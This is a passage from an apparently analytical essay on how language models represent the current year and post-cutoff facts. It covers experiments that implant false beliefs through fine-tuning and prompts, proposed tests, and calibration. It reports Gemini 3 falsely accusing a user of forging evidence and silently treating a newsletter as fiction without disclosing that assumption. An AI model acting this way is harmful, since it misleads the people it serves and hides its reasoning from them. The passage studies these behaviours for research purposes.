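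Slocum and colleagues chose surprising events from after the cutoff, such as the fall of Syria's president Assad, and in their false versions the event often had not happened. They noticed that the unedited Llama's answers in the related tasks often fitted the false version, although nobody had implanted it. A model can therefore reason as if a later event had not happened just because it expects things to continue as they were, even if it has no stored fact about the event.

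*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried to make a model hold facts from its prompt as firmly as facts from its training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated before it in a marked section of the prompt. When they put new false facts in that section, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. A readout of the original model's activations showed words such as "false" and "wrong" when the prompt contained a false fact, and these words largely disappeared after the training.

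Facts dated after the cutoff were an exception, since the trained models still attributed them to the prompt. The test counts this as a failure, but it would be a good answer for a real date, because "according to my instructions, it is November 2026" gives both the correct year and its correct source.

### The same tests for the current year

| Test | What it would look like for the year | Has anyone carried it out? |
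|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "What year is it?" | Yes, on open models with up to 27 billion weights |
| Related reasoning | Work out the age of someone born in 1990, or plan next year's budget | Only for verb tenses, apart from isolated reports such as wrong dates in code |
| Resistance to challenge | Argue against the model's year for several turns | Only in anecdotes such as Karpathy's |
| Internal representation | Check whether the activations treat "It is 2026" like a true statement | Partly |

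The entry "partly" refers to work by van Adrichem and colleagues. They found a component of the activations that controls verb tense, but did not test whether the model represents a statement about the current year as true. Only Google could run that test on Gemini 3.

The challenge would be easy to run on any chatbot. A tester could give one copy of a model the right date and argue for the old one, then do the reverse with another copy. If both copies switched dates equally often, the model would just be agreeing with the tester. If it kept the old date but gave up the right one, that would be good evidence of a stored belief.

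A date in the system prompt is a prompted fact, so the results for prompted facts suggest that a model might use it in ordinary tasks but drop it when a user objects. But the facts Slocum and colleagues supplied were false, and most contradicted things the model had learned. A correct date contradicts only an outdated assumption, so a model might be less likely to drop it.

Even a good result would leave some doubt about what the model believes. The current date is a fact about the model's own situation. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* doesn't claim that models believe such facts, because its tests can't distinguish a model that believes one from a model that goes along with it.

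### Testing the readings

A stored belief would explain why Gemini 3 kept denying the date through several rounds of evidence. But the model accepted the date after one search, which seems too easy for such a firm belief. One possible reply is that the search was the first evidence Karpathy couldn't have forged. This is reasonable, but it adds distrust of the user to the explanation, because strength of belief alone doesn't explain why one kind of evidence failed and another succeeded.

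Gemini 3's reasoning traces mention tests, satire and simulated search results, which suggests that it denies later events because it distrusts what it is shown. But a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer, so the suspicion could be an explanation generated for a denial that the weights already favoured. Even if the distrust is real, it may come from an outdated belief about the current year, which would be the obvious reason for a model to suspect an article from 2026 but not a similar one from 2023.

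Models can be suspicious of news without being wrong about the date. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, four models called nearly half of the genuine passages fabricated, even though the prompt gave the date of the forecast. To separate the two causes, a tester could present the same surprising report with a date before or after the cutoff, and have it come from either the user or a search tool. If only the date affected whether the model believed the report, that would point to a stored year, whereas if only the source did, that would point to distrust.

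The explanation that refusals are a trained habit has some of the best experimental support. Fine-tuning OLMo 2 on examples with shifted years changed the year it stated almost exactly as intended. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, the unedited Llama declined to answer half of the open questions about later events, citing its cutoff. After fine-tuning on documents about such an event, it still declined 20% of the time, even though its weights now held an answer. These remaining refusals look more like trained replies than reports of what the model has learned.

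Yet a trained reply can't have included the details that Gemini 3 picked out in Karpathy's thumbnails. Habit might supply only the opening "no", and the model might then argue for the position it has taken. This is plausible because Slocum and colleagues found that a model rarely reverses a conclusion it reaches early in its reasoning. But a habit that can produce new reasons for any denial is hard to distinguish from a belief. Indirect questions, such as how old someone is, would be the best way to tell them apart, because a model that had only learned to deny the date would have no reason to get the age wrong.

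The idea that a model has several separate dispositions, rather than one stored belief, fits the widest range of results. After an edit to its weights, a model can state one year while its verb tenses imply another two centuries away. When told to answer as of a past date, GPT-5 stopped claiming to know later figures but was as accurate as before. Gemini 3 gave reasonable answers even though its reasoning traces treated the present as fiction. Context and memory may not even compete in a fixed place in a model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier findings that parts of the attention mechanism that favour one source can switch to the other when the conflict changes slightly.

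One objection to this reading is that people are inconsistent too, and we still say that they have beliefs. Another is that it could accommodate any result, but it does make a prediction that could fail, which is that changing one measure of the year will leave the others unchanged. The prediction held for weight editing in a model with one billion weights. It held less well for Qwen 3.5 27B, where one sentence in the prompt shifted both the stated year and the verb tenses to match the target year in about half of cases. Larger models may represent the date in a more unified way, and the document experiments show that a model can treat a single fact consistently across very different tasks. How unified the date is in Gemini 3 or any other large commercial model is unknown.

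### Error, lying and calibration

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. To call Gemini 3's denial a lie, we would need evidence that it had identified the right year and hid it. This could be reasoning that concluded it was 2025, followed by an answer that denied it, or a probe showing that its activations represented "it is 2025" as true. No such evidence has come to light, and an honest mistake explains the conversation at least as well. The accusation that Karpathy had forged his evidence was false and unfair, but it could also follow from the mistake about the year.

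Gemini 3 treated Alice Blair's newsletter as fiction and returned the edits without telling her. It may not have written anything it represented as false, but she would have wanted to know about the assumption. If a model has only separate dispositions, there may be no clear answer to whether it lied, because there is no single belief to compare with its statement.

The difference matters for the remedy. Training a model to be more honest won't stop it from giving the wrong year by honest mistake, but it may get the model to mention its assumptions, which would have helped Blair.

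An honest denial can still be badly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, and similarly at other levels. Suppose that holders of a certain kind of office stay for five years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. The probability that someone has left after *t* years is

1 − e<sup>−*t*/5</sup>

Suppose a model whose information is 15 months old names 100 current office-holders with 99% confidence in each. That confidence implies about one error, but about 22 of the names will be wrong. The model isn't lying, since each name was correct when it learned it, but it has made no allowance for the time since then. If it then rejects a user's report that one of these people has left, it is also ignoring evidence.

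A model's confidence in a stored answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is still true, because it mostly reflects how well the model learned the fact. Wu and colleagues tried comparing a model's confidence with and without the document and choosing the answer with relatively higher confidence. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on a set full of deliberately false documents, but it also made the model about four times as likely to keep a wrong answer when the document was right. When a famous office-holder has just been replaced, the old name may appear in thousands of articles and the new one in a single search result. Choosing the more confident answer would then tend to keep the old name.
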